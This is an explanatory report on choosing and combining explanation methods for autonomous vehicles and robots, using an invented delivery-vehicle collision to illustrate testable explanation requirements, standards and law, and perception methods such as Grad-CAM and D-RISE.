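# Choosing and combining explanation methods for AI systems with several components

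## The parts of an autonomous system and the kinds of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops ways to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. Autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles, delivery vehicles and service robots pose a special difficulty because each runs several kinds of software side by side. One program interprets camera images, another chooses a manoeuvre, and a third controls the brakes and steering. These programs compute in very different ways, so a method that explains one often cannot explain another.

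A component is a part of the system, such as an object detector, that has its own inputs and outputs. An explanation method is a procedure that produces information about why a component or the whole system gave an output. An explainer is software that applies one or more of these methods to a component.

Many existing explanation methods for robots cover a single component. *HEXAR* (2026), a proposal for organising explanations in robots, cites earlier work that used attention maps and feature importance to explain a robot's choice of whom to address, and text templates that draw on the planner's constraints and parameters to explain motion planning. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) considers such work necessary but insufficient for a system of several components. Since each component may operate on quite different principles, Winikoff proposes one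 explainer per component behind a single interface.

### Perception, planning and control

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 84 publications, divides the software of an automated vehicle into perception, planning (grouped with prediction) and control. This modular division is traditional, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), although some newer systems train the stages jointly around the final driving behaviour.

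Perception takes in raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It outputs a description of the surroundings: where the road is, which objects are on it, and a class for each object, usually with a score for how strongly the data support that class. Perception here includes localisation, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, though other reviewers treat it as a separate stage. Most modern detectors are deep neural networks, which turn pixel values into a label through millions of learned parameters that have no names or meanings a person could read off. An engineer who wants to know why a network produced a label therefore usually looks for the regions of the input image that mattered. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, produces a heat map of those regions, typically from the activity in the network's last layer. For lidar, Kuznietsov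 and colleagues describe a method by Schinagl and colleagues that systematically removes laser points and records how the detector's output changes.

Planning starts from perception's description of the scene, predictions of where other road users will go, a map and a destination. It works at several levels, from choosing a route through the road network, to choosing a manoeuvre such as a lane change, to computing a trajectory that the vehicle can physically follow without a collision. Many planners generate candidate manoeuvres, score each one and select the best. Monte Carlo tree search, a common technique, simulates sequences of manoeuvres and keeps the results in a tree that an engineer can inspect afterwards. The rejected candidates are well suited to explaining a decision because they are already in terms that people use about driving, and a statement that the vehicle kept its lane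 means little unless one knows what else it could have done and how those options scored. However, as Kuznietsov and colleagues point out, somebody with extensive knowledge of driving has to define these readable manoeuvres by hand, which may not scale to more complex decisions.

Control turns the planned trajectory into commands for the motor, brakes and steering, and continually corrects them using sensor feedback. A typical controller follows the trajectory as closely as it can and does not choose between manoeuvres. *Bibliometric and Visualization Analysis of Path Planning and Trajectory Tracking Research* describes this execution as constrained by vehicle dynamics and stability. When the vehicle departs from its plan, a useful explanation gives the command the plan required, the command the controller issued, and the limit that accounts for the difference. Kuznietsov and colleagues review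 a design by Zheng and colleagues in which a neural network outputs a command and a separate mathematical step moves it into a set of safe commands. The size of that correction shows how much the safety limit changed the network's command.

### The delivery vehicle case

Winikoff opens with a scenario in which a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian and an investigator asks the system why it did not stop. The system first answers that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator learns only after further questions that the image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian as human, because the packages the pedestrian was carrying obscured the view.

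The following invented case is similar, with numbers for checking each explanation. A delivery vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) when a person carrying boxes becomes visible in its lane, 24 m ahead. The detector's score for the class "person" is 0.31, below that class's threshold of 0.50, so it outputs "light debris" until the vehicle is 10 m away. The planner assigns a penalty of 4 to keeping the lane (1 for delay and 3 for driving over debris) and 6 to moving over, so it keeps the lane. At 10 m, the detector outputs "person" and the controller brakes at its limit of 3 m/s².

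| Distance to the person | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 m | The person becomes visible; the detector outputs "light debris" (person score 0.31, threshold 0.50) and the planner keeps the lane (cost 4 against 6) |
| 20 m | The specification requires the detector to have recognised a person by this point |
| 16 m | Last point at which the vehicle still has room to move over |
| 10 m | The "light debris" label ends; the controller starts to brake at 3 m/s², the maximum under the specification |
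| 0 m | The vehicle touches the person at 2 m/s |

Under constant braking, the square of the final speed equals the square of the initial speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance. Here that gives 8² − 2 × 3 × 10 = 4, so the speed at contact was 2 m/s. This calculation leaves out reaction time. A full stop from 8 m/s takes 8² / (2 × 3), or about 10.7 m, so the vehicle had about 70 cm too little room. The wrong label had lasted for 14 m, which is 1.75 seconds at 8 m/s.

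### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as the label "light debris" on this approach. A global explanation concerns how a component or system behaves in general. For the detector, it might show how the person score falls as boxes cover more of the body, measured over a large set of test images. Kuznietsov and colleagues add an intermediate scope, the cohort, for explanations that hold for a group of inputs.

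Explanations also differ in where they come from. A person or program builds a post-hoc explanation from outside the decision process, after or alongside the decision. For example, an engineer might cover parts of the camera image and rerun the detector to see whether the label changes. An introspective explanation comes from the process that produced the decision, in terms a person can understand. The planner's two costs, 4 and 6, are an example, because the planner compared those numbers to make its decision. Neural networks rarely provide introspective explanations, but developers can build them in. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes CW-Net, which ties the reasoning of an existing neural planner to concepts that people can interpret and that the system uses directly in its driving decisions. Its developers ran it on public roads.

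Kuznietsov and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "ante-hoc" for explanations that come directly from the information in the decision process. They judge these more trustworthy and easier to verify, though available for fewer kinds of system. Post-hoc methods need access only to the system and its inputs and outputs, so an engineer can apply them to almost any system.

An attribution gives each input feature or image region a score for its contribution to an output. For instance, a heat map over the camera image might place most of the score for "light debris" on the boxes and very little on the legs below them. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against reading such a map as a statement of cause, because the importance scores can often be altered without changing the model's prediction.

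People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Such questions are contrastive, and the alternative is called the foil. In "Why did the vehicle keep its lane rather than move over?", the foil is moving over. At 20 m, the answer is that keeping the lane had a cost of 4 and moving over had a cost of 6. At 12 m, a further reason is that the vehicle no longer had the 16 m it needs to move over. People often leave the foil unspoken, as in "Why didn't you stop?", so an explainer has to work out which alternative they meant.

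A counterfactual states what would have happened if something had been different. If the detector had recognised the person at 20 m and the controller had braked at once, the vehicle would have stopped after 10.7 m, with more than 9 m to spare. Winikoff distinguishes contrastive from counterfactual questions by what the questioner supplies. Someone asking a contrastive question supplies the outcome, and perhaps the foil, and wants to learn what made the difference, whereas someone asking a counterfactual question supplies the difference and wants to learn the outcome. The software can answer a counterfactual question by calculating or simulating one changed case, but for a contrastive question it has to search for the factor that separates the fact from the foil.

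A surrogate model is a simpler model that engineers train to imitate another and then read in its place. If a neural network had done the planning, an engineer could record thousands of its decisions and fit a small decision tree to them. One branch might read "if the object is light debris and moving over costs more than 5, keep the lane". Kuznietsov and colleagues note that it is difficult to measure how well the surrogate represents the original. A tree that reproduces 95 per cent of a planner's decisions may fail to reproduce the rare ones that lead to accidents.

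Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the output. The explanation "the person appeared too late for the delivery vehicle to stop" would sound reasonable but be unfaithful, since the person was visible at 24 m and the vehicle needed less than 11 m to stop. Kuznietsov and colleagues call explanations "plausible" if they are intuitively right, whether or not they are true. They see the main danger in attention weights, the numbers that control how much each part of the input counts in many neural networks. People who accept a plausible but false explanation may rely on the system too much or too little. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) extends the warning to networks that plan a vehicle's path directly from several cameras, where the network's attention may not match the visual evidence behind the plan.

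### Which components researchers have studied

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviewed 135 papers on explainable autonomous vehicles and concluded that research had concentrated on control and perception and lacked in-depth studies of planning and localisation. The journal version, *Advancing Explainable AV Systems* (Tekkesinoglu et al., 2025), classifies 89 papers under control, 24 under perception, 16 under planning and 2 under localisation. Another 5 cover several operations, and one paper appears under both perception and control.

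Kuznietsov and colleagues report nearly the reverse. Their summary tables list 36 works on planning and prediction, 22 on perception, 20 on systems trained end to end, and only 2 on control. They describe control as consistently more neglected than the other tasks.

Much of the conflict probably comes from different uses of the word "control". Tekkesinoglu and colleagues include many studies about telling people what the vehicle is doing, for example through a message that the car is stopping because a cyclist has stopped in its lane, or a display that shows pedestrians what the vehicle is about to do. Of their 89 control papers, 52 address users of this kind. Kuznietsov and colleagues use the word only for the software that executes a planned motion, and they list the choice of an action under planning or end-to-end systems. The searches also differed. One group used Google Scholar with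 terms that included "feedback" and "communication", while the other searched three indexing databases and kept only papers that proposed a concrete system or method and were motivated at least partly by safety or trust.

The narrower definition is the relevant one for someone who has to explain a brake controller, and very little work met it. Both counts include little work on localisation, and none of the 22 perception entries in Kuznietsov and colleagues' tables has localisation as its task. Both groups searched the literature only up to 2023, so the count dated 2025 covers no newer work.

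Only 67 of the 135 papers in the journal review specify who the explanation is for: 32 name drivers, 8 passengers, 7 both, 16 pedestrians and 4 other vehicles. The rest mostly address technical readers. The review does not list accident investigators as a separate audience.

### The questions after the contact

Winikoff observes that a software engineer debugging a system has different needs from a lawyer building a liability case. The people who would want an explanation of the delivery vehicle also differ in their needs.

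A passenger would ask why the vehicle braked so late and why it did not drive around the person. The passenger would probably also want to know whether the same thing could happen again on the rest of the trip.

An engineer would ask why the person score was 0.31 rather than 0.50 or more, which parts of the image kept it down, and which other loads or postures make the detector fail in the same way. The engineer would also ask how high the cost of debris would have to be for the planner to choose moving over.

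An investigator would ask which component first departed from its specification, and whether the controller braked as hard as the specification allowed. They would also ask whether the vehicle would have stopped in time if the detector had met the 20 m requirement, and what proof there is that nobody has altered the records since.

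## Writing down what must be explained, to whom and how reliably

An explanation requirement is a testable statement of which question an explanation must answer, for whom, how fast and how reliably. Official demands for explainability often fall short of this. In *2.8 Explainability*, guidance for the automotive industry, Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation from the UK's National Physical Laboratory that "decisions by automated systems must be explainable", and criticise the consultation paper containing it for not giving a fuller guide to requirements.

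No test could show that a system violates this recommendation. The maker of the delivery vehicle could satisfy it with a heat map over the camera image, the sentence "the lane was passable", or even a complete printout of the detector's parameters. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, a paper from 2018, point out that almost any program can "explain" itself by dumping its memory contents at every instruction, which helps nobody. A developer therefore cannot build towards such a requirement, and a buyer cannot reject a product for failing it.

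An explanation requirement is testable only if it specifies who will ask, which decision the answer will inform, when that person needs it, and how much error is acceptable for that decision.

### Who asks and what they will do with the answer

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes eight classes of people who may want an explanation of a machine-learning system. The delivery vehicle's passenger is an end user, someone who uses the system and is also affected by it. The pedestrian is a "prediction-recipient", someone the system affects who doesn't use it. A remote operator would be an expert user. The other classes are regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. The paper concentrates on people outside the development team, so its list has no maintenance engineer, but Omeiza and Kunze's list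 for autonomous vehicles includes the technicians who repair and maintain the vehicles.

McDermid and colleagues name six purposes an explanation can serve: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in an output before acting on it, consent and control, challenge to a decision, and continual improvement of the system. The purpose largely determines the kind of explanation needed. Somebody challenging a decision needs a local explanation after the event, and a regulator deciding on approval needs a global one before deployment. Ward adds in *Interpretability requirements* that predicting future behaviour may matter more than explaining past events in a project that cannot accept any accident. McDermid and colleagues based their list on experience with developers, industry and regulators and call for empirical work to confirm it, so it is best used as a prompt for interviews.

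Job titles are a poor substitute for those interviews. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For example, an engineer at the delivery company may ask an investigator's question on the day of an accident. It is safer to define each requirement by a question and a decision, and to name the role that typically faces them.

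Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, shows one way to collect the questions. Patel interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before hitting stationary emergency vehicles. Patel grouped their questions by the action concerned: perception, steering and braking, warning the driver and disengaging, and the designers' choices in training the system. Patel then turned the questions into requirements and looked for explanation methods that could meet them. This proof of concept showed that the procedure yields requirements, but not that the resulting explanations help people.

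The form of the question also matters. Omeiza and Kunze report a user study in which participants received one of four kinds of explanation of a vehicle's behaviour: a plain description of the action, a factual reason, a contrastive explanation or a counterfactual. The contrastive group did best on tests of understanding in every category of driving event except near misses. It was also the only group that made more positive comments about trust afterwards. A requirement for passengers should therefore name the foil (the alternative to what the vehicle did) where possible.

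### When the answer is needed

McDermid and colleagues divide explanations into those given before an output, with it, and after it. In their summary table, end users receive explanations at the time of the decision, but they doubt that these would be useful in practice to drivers of autonomous vehicles. They also suggest that a more powerful model might be justifiable if investigators can still analyse it after an incident.

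The delivery vehicle slowed from 8 m/s to 2 m/s at 3 m/s², so only 2 seconds passed between the start of braking and the contact. A passenger could do little with a reason in that time. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, write that a quick explanation can be useful to prepare passengers for emergency braking, and that one given well before an event can be more detailed. In the delivery vehicle, a spoken "braking" would prepare passengers, and the reason could wait until the vehicle had stopped.

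The choice of method also depends on how soon the explanation is needed. McDermid and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, on models that predict when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. Producing the results took one to two minutes on a modest computer. That is too slow for a passenger who has just asked a question, but the delay would matter little to an investigator.

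### Source, Depth and Scope

Once the question is clear, whoever wrote it has to specify what kind of information would answer it. Sheh and Monteath propose three dimensions for specifying this.

Source is where the explanatory information comes from, and corresponds to the distinction between post-hoc and introspective explanations. Sheh and Monteath treat the two as ends of a continuum. For example, an explainer that reads some of a network's internal values lies between them, because those values may not have produced the decision in the way the explanation describes.

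Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An "attribute identity" explanation, the shallowest kind, states which inputs mattered. An "attribute use" explanation adds how they mattered, which requires some information about the boundary between one output and another. A "model" explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge produced the model. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features misled it, and they would also want the model explanation because it may indicate where else the system will make the same mistake.

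The scope of an explanation is whether it is meant to justify a particular decision (or group of decisions) or to teach someone how the system behaves more generally. This is close to the distinction between local and global explanations.

| Dimension | Value | Possible answer about the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Post-hoc | An engineer covers parts of the image and reports how the detector's output changes |
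| Source | Introspective | The planner compared a cost of 4 for keeping the lane with 6 for moving over |
| Depth | Attribute identity | The boxes were the part of the image that mattered most |
| Depth | Attribute use | The person score was 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50 |
| Depth | Model | The training images included very few people carrying boxes |
| Scope | Justification | The vehicle kept its lane on this approach because that option cost less |
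| Scope | Teaching | With the other costs unchanged, the planner moves over once the debris penalty exceeds 5 |

At a debris penalty of 5, keeping the lane would cost 6 with the delay included, the same as moving over.

A readable type of model does not guarantee a useful answer on any of these dimensions. Sheh and Monteath describe a decision tree that has to learn the simple boundary y = x. Because each branch tests one variable at a time, the tree breaks the diagonal into many small rules, and a person can learn no more from them than from the weights of a neural network.

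Two of Sheh and Monteath's applications show how much requirements can differ. In one, a user asks a service robot why it took the long way around a building, and the robot answers that Fred told it to go that way last week. This answer has model depth because it refers to past experience. Sheh and Monteath hold that this user does not need an introspective explanation. They add that it may even be better to give an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept than the true one, provided it plausibly explains the robot's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it.

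For forensic and compliance work, such as investigating a self-driving car, the paper requires an introspective source and model depth. The scope may be justification, if the investigator wants the reason for one decision, or teaching, if the investigator wants to understand what the system will do more generally. (The passage swaps the labels Depth and Scope, but the paper's definitions make the meaning clear.) According to the paper, investigators will probably need less help with presentation because they are heavily invested in understanding the decision.

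### Whether a plausible account is enough for a passenger

Winikoff and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that an explanation system that invents reasons could mislead people and so be worse than no explanation, and they make no exception for ordinary users. The draft of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also includes the word "honest" in its definition of transparency so that false or deceptive information cannot comply (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021, *IEEE P7001*).

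Neither side tests its position on users, but the delivery vehicle gives reasons to prefer the stricter one. A passenger who believes that the person appeared too late may reasonably continue the trip. In fact the detector made a mistake, which could happen again at the next loading bay, and the passenger has no way of noticing that the real cause was different. Sheh and Monteath themselves warn that end users may be unable to tell a post-hoc explanation from an introspective one, and that the distinction is vital for predicting behaviour in critical systems.

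An untrue explanation can also cause legal trouble later. Buiten and colleagues expect courts to ask what explanations users received before and during operation, for instance to decide whether a user met a duty to monitor the system. The explanations a vehicle gave its passenger could therefore become evidence.

Sheh and Monteath are right that an ordinary user seldom needs an explanation taken directly from the decision process. Winikoff and colleagues accept explanations from a separate model if developers try to align it with the one that makes the decisions and test how well the two match. An explanation for a passenger can therefore be post-hoc, short and free of technical detail, but the reason it gives must be true. If the software cannot determine the reason in time, it should report that the cause is not yet known.

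### The scoresheet, field by field

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet both for specifying explainability and for assessing existing systems. Before filling it in, the assessor identifies the stakeholders, their goals, and the risks acceptable in the application. For example, an elderly person with a domestic robot needs less information about how it works than the agency that certifies it.

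| Field | Choices | Possible entry for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Whether source code, training data, developers and trusted domain experts are available | All available to the manufacturer's engineers; an investigator has to request them |
| Veracity | Not applicable, low or high, with the steps taken to ensure reliability | Planner high, because its costs come from the decision itself; detector low until tests support its explanations |
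| Global explanations | How the system works; how well it works | Manual available; detection rates for people carrying loads missing |
| Features of local explanations | Individually customised; interactive; with confidence; with scope of generalisation | Person score of 0.31 reported with its threshold |
| Concepts used | Examples, features, beliefs, events or percepts, goals, actions, preferences, values, other | Detector: features; planner: actions and preferences |
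| Questions about the past | Did, why, why not, contrastive | Why did the vehicle keep its lane rather than move over? |
| Questions about the future | Will, why, why not, contrastive | Will the vehicle move over for the object ahead? |
| Hypothetical questions | What if, how to be, how to still be | What debris penalty would make the planner move over, and which penalties would leave its choice unchanged? |
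| Automation | Full, partial or manual | Planner full; detector partial |

"Scope of generalisation" here means the range within which an explanation holds. In the delivery case, "the vehicle kept its lane because that cost less" holds only while the detector reports light debris and the penalty stays below 5. A separate checklist expands the two global entries. It covers the system's structure and process, its performance, risks and limitations, and the source, size and preparation of any training data.

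Winikoff and colleagues suggest checking veracity with pairs of scenarios. The assessor finds two situations in which the system behaves differently and looks at the explanation for one of them. If the explanation mentions only features both situations share, it cannot contain the real reason. "There was an object in the lane" would fail this check, because there is sometimes also an object in the lane when the vehicle moves over.

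For a system with several modules, they prefer one sheet annotated to show which answers apply to which module, with separate sheets if the annotations become too cluttered. One of their six worked examples is a taxi-scheduling system whose planner records enough information for reliable explanations, although people have to assemble them by hand. The system's deep reinforcement learning module, which learned by trial and error, provides no explanations. In another example, ChatGPT answered a surprisingly wide range of questions about its travel recommendations, but nothing showed that the answers reflected the actual reasons. It would have looked like one of the better systems if judged only by the number of question types it answered.

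When the scoresheet was published, only its authors had used it. It has no field for response time, and a rating of "high" veracity is a judgement with no error rate. It works well as a list of things to ask for, but whoever writes the requirement still has to supply the numbers.

### The IEEE 7001 levels

IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2022) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield and colleagues give the levels for users of robots in the draft, slightly abbreviated:

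| Level | Requirement for end users | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No information |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A page on how the vehicle responds to objects in its lane |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | An app in which the passenger places an object in front of a simulated vehicle |
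| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The reason for the late braking |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The vehicle's response to a person carrying boxes |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | None |

Winikoff and colleagues' own summary of the end-user scale includes a level 5, in which explanation is continuous and adapts to the user's information needs and context.

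The levels for end users are not cumulative, so a designer may provide the simulation of level 2 without the manual of level 1. For accident investigators, each level includes the one below, and level 4 requires the vehicle to log the reasons for its high-level decisions. Under the standard, the people responsible for the system choose the level, and Winfield and colleagues recommend basing that choice on an ethical risk assessment. In their fictional specification for a hospital vacuum cleaner, the company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators. It also records why it does not need the higher levels, which is a useful practice for anyone drafting requirements.

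An assessor checks only whether a system demonstrably has the property that a level describes. This makes the levels far easier to test than a requirement such as "decisions must be explainable", but they are still coarse. A "why" function would have the property described in level 3 whether it answered in one second or one hour, and the level does not specify how often the answers must be correct.

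### What the law requires and what is guidance

The main binding text in the European Union is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In the wording adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

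Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant adverse effects on them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of the three articles sets a response time or an error rate for explanations.

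The application dates changed in 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision, the rules that include Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk through the product laws in Annex I. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment frameworks. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. However, it depends on the classification of Annex III systems as high-risk, which starts only in December 2027, so the right it grants probably has little practical effect before then.

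These articles may not apply directly to the delivery vehicle. Annex III does not list driving, so Article 86 would not entitle the injured pedestrian to an explanation. Under the 2024 text, Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to motor vehicles or aircraft approved under their own EU laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes further rules under those laws. A small delivery robot might come under the machinery rules, which the 2026 regulation also amended. The manufacturer therefore has to find out which product law covers the vehicle before copying any article into a specification.

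The 2026 regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Its recitals limit the term to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and exclude those that only provide convenience or optimise performance. A pedestrian detector intended to prevent collisions would probably qualify, while software that only shortens delivery routes would not.

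Liability law creates a less direct need for explanations. According to Buiten and colleagues, a claimant suing a producer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A claimant suing a user generally has to prove that the user was at fault or breached a duty, and that this caused the harm. For the delivery vehicle, useful evidence would include the detector's failure to recognise the person, its failure rate across the fleet, and what would have happened with a correct label. Buiten and colleagues add that a court may not always need a detailed account of the system's reasoning to decide who is liable.

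Other documents offer guidance without imposing duties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the explanations people need while operating a system from those engineers and investigators need during development or after an event. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes approaches to explainability and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life. This specification and IEEE 7001 are voluntary unless a contract or regulation refers to them.

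### Three requirements for the delivery vehicle

The following requirements use invented limits, which a real project would set from its own interviews and risk assessment.

The passenger must decide whether to continue the trip. A wrong reason could endanger someone, while the answer "not yet known" only causes inconvenience, so the requirement treats the two differently.

> When a passenger asks why the vehicle braked late or why it did not drive around an object, the vehicle shall answer within 5 seconds, in at most 40 words and without technical terms. The answer shall give the cause and state whether the same thing could happen again on this trip. In 300 staged events with known causes, the vehicle shall name the correct cause at least 270 times and otherwise say that the cause is not yet known. It shall never name a wrong cause. After hearing the answer, at least 45 of 50 passengers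 without technical training shall correctly state whether the event could happen again.

The number of staged events depends on the error rate the project will tolerate. If testers find no wrong answer in n independent and representative cases, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of wrong answers is below roughly 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 cases. In the delivery case, an acceptable answer would be: "The vehicle mistook a person carrying boxes for light debris, so it did not brake or move over in time. This could happen again on this trip." The answer "the person appeared too late" would fail the whole test.

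The maintenance engineer has to decide whether to collect more training images, change the detector's threshold or raise the planner's debris penalty. The engineer will test any repair before release, so an occasional wrong lead wastes time but does little other harm.

> Within one working day of a report that the detector missed a person, the explainers shall give the maintenance engineer: (1) the image regions that kept the person score below 0.50; (2) the kinds of load and posture with which the detector misses more than 5 per cent of people at 20 m, and the number of training images of each kind; and (3) the debris penalty above which the planner would have moved over. Testers shall check the image regions on 100 pairs of recordings that differ only in whether the person carries a load, and in which the detector misses only the loaded person. Replacing the named regions with their counterparts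 from the unloaded recording shall raise the score to at least 0.50 in at least 90 pairs. Replacing other regions of the same total size shall do so in at most 10 pairs. New images shall confirm the miss rate for at least nine in ten of the listed kinds, and a rerun of the planner shall confirm the penalty.

This requirement combines justification with teaching and reaches model depth through the training images. The explainer for the detector may be post-hoc, since the paired recordings test its answers. For the planner, the correct figure is 5, the penalty at which its choice changes. In a rerun with a penalty of 4.9, the planner should keep the lane at a cost of 5.9. With a penalty of 5.1, it should move over, because the cost of keeping the lane would rise to 6.1.

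The accident investigator has to establish what failed and may recommend taking the whole fleet off the road. Accuracy matters more than speed here, and others will contest the findings.

> Within 72 hours of a request, the operator shall give the investigator a report that identifies the first component to depart from its specification, compares the controller's braking with the specified maximum, and calculates whether the vehicle would have stopped if every component had met its specification. The report shall include every explanation the vehicle gave its passenger. Each statement shall cite a time-stamped record and be labelled "introspective" or "post-hoc", and each post-hoc statement shall give the measured error rate of its method. In 60 staged incidents with a known fault, the report shall identify the correct component every time, and an independent examiner shall reach the same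 result from the records. Calculated speeds shall agree with measured speeds to within 0.1 m/s. The integrity check shall detect any record that a tester alters.

Sixty staged incidents without an error rule out only error rates above about 5 per cent, so an independent examiner also checks the result. For the delivery vehicle, the report should attribute the failure to the detector and confirm that the vehicle would have stopped in time if the detector had met its 20 m requirement. A report that blamed the controller because the vehicle failed to stop would not meet the explanation requirement, since the controller braked as hard as its specification allowed.

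## Explaining perception components

No single method can meet the maintenance engineer's requirement, which covers individual images, groups of images and the training data. Gradient-based heat maps and random masking explain one image at a time. Concepts and prototypes connect a network's internal values to properties a person can recognise. Training-data tracing searches for the examples that led to an error.

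Below, "bounding box" means the rectangle a detector draws around an object, and "carried boxes" means the load that the pedestrian was holding.

### Heat maps from gradients

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the heat-map method of that name for convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The calculation usually uses the last convolutional layer and has three steps:

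1. The explainer runs the network on the image and selects one score, y, such as the score for "person".
2. For each feature map Aₖ, it calculates how much y would change if the value at each grid position changed slightly. The average of these gradients is the map's weight, αₖ.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

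For a grid with Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Setting negative totals to zero can hide the reason for a missed pedestrian. Suppose two feature maps affect the person score. One responds to legs, with a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to cardboard edges, with a weight of −0.8. Over the legs, the maps have values of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37. Over the carried boxes, the values are 0.2 and 1.0, which gives 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70, and the last step sets this to zero. The heat map would show the legs but leave the boxes as blank as the empty road. To see what lowered the score, an engineer has to keep the negative values or make a second map for "light debris".

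Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. However, its maps are coarse, and a person 24 m away may cover only one or two positions in the grid. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the carried boxes were absent.

### From one score to many bounding boxes

A classifier produces one list of class scores for the whole image, while a detector produces many candidate bounding boxes, each with its own position and scores, and then discards most of them. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) reports that for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, considers 1,000 candidates. RetinaNet, which does both in one stage, considers 163,206.

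An engineer therefore has to decide which candidate to explain, and whether to explain its label or its position. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied Grad-CAM to single detections by YOLOv3, a one-stage detector. The maps highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of only the chosen one. On a busy pavement, such a map for one pedestrian would also highlight the others.

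Later gradient methods produce a separate map for each detection. *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) does this by constraining Grad-CAM to the bounding box. But such a map can leave out evidence the detector used outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used ski poles to recognise skis and a tap to locate a sink.

A missed object is even harder to explain, because there may be no bounding box and therefore no score from which to calculate a gradient. Grad-CAM could be used on the delivery vehicle's detector only because a candidate box covered the pedestrian and had a person score of 0.31.

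### Random masking for detectors

Petsiuk and colleagues designed D-RISE to deal with both problems. It shows which regions of an image a detector needs to produce a given bounding box with a given label. It extends a method for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE*, and needs access only to the detector's inputs and outputs.

1. The engineer specifies a target, which consists of a bounding box and a class. The detector need not have produced it, so the engineer can draw a bounding box around a missed person.
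2. The explainer generates random masks, 5,000 in most of the published examples. Each begins as a 16 by 16 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible. The explainer then enlarges and blurs the grid and shifts it by a random amount.
3. It runs the detector on every masked image and collects the candidate bounding boxes.
4. It compares each candidate with the target. The highest similarity becomes the weight of that mask.
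5. It adds up all the masks, each multiplied by its weight. Regions that were visible whenever the detector came close to the target end up with high values.

The similarity in step 4 is a product:

similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area that the two bounding boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two boxes' lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the proportions are the same and 0 if the lists have no class in common. Objectness is the detector's score for the presence of any object. The explainer leaves it out if the detector does not calculate one.

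Multiplying overlap by class similarity keeps other objects from distorting the result. Suppose one candidate has an overlap of 0.8 with the target and a class similarity of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.40. Another candidate looks much more like a person, with a class similarity of 0.9, but it belongs to somebody further along the pavement and has an overlap of only 0.2, which gives 0.18. The mask's weight is the larger product, 0.40.

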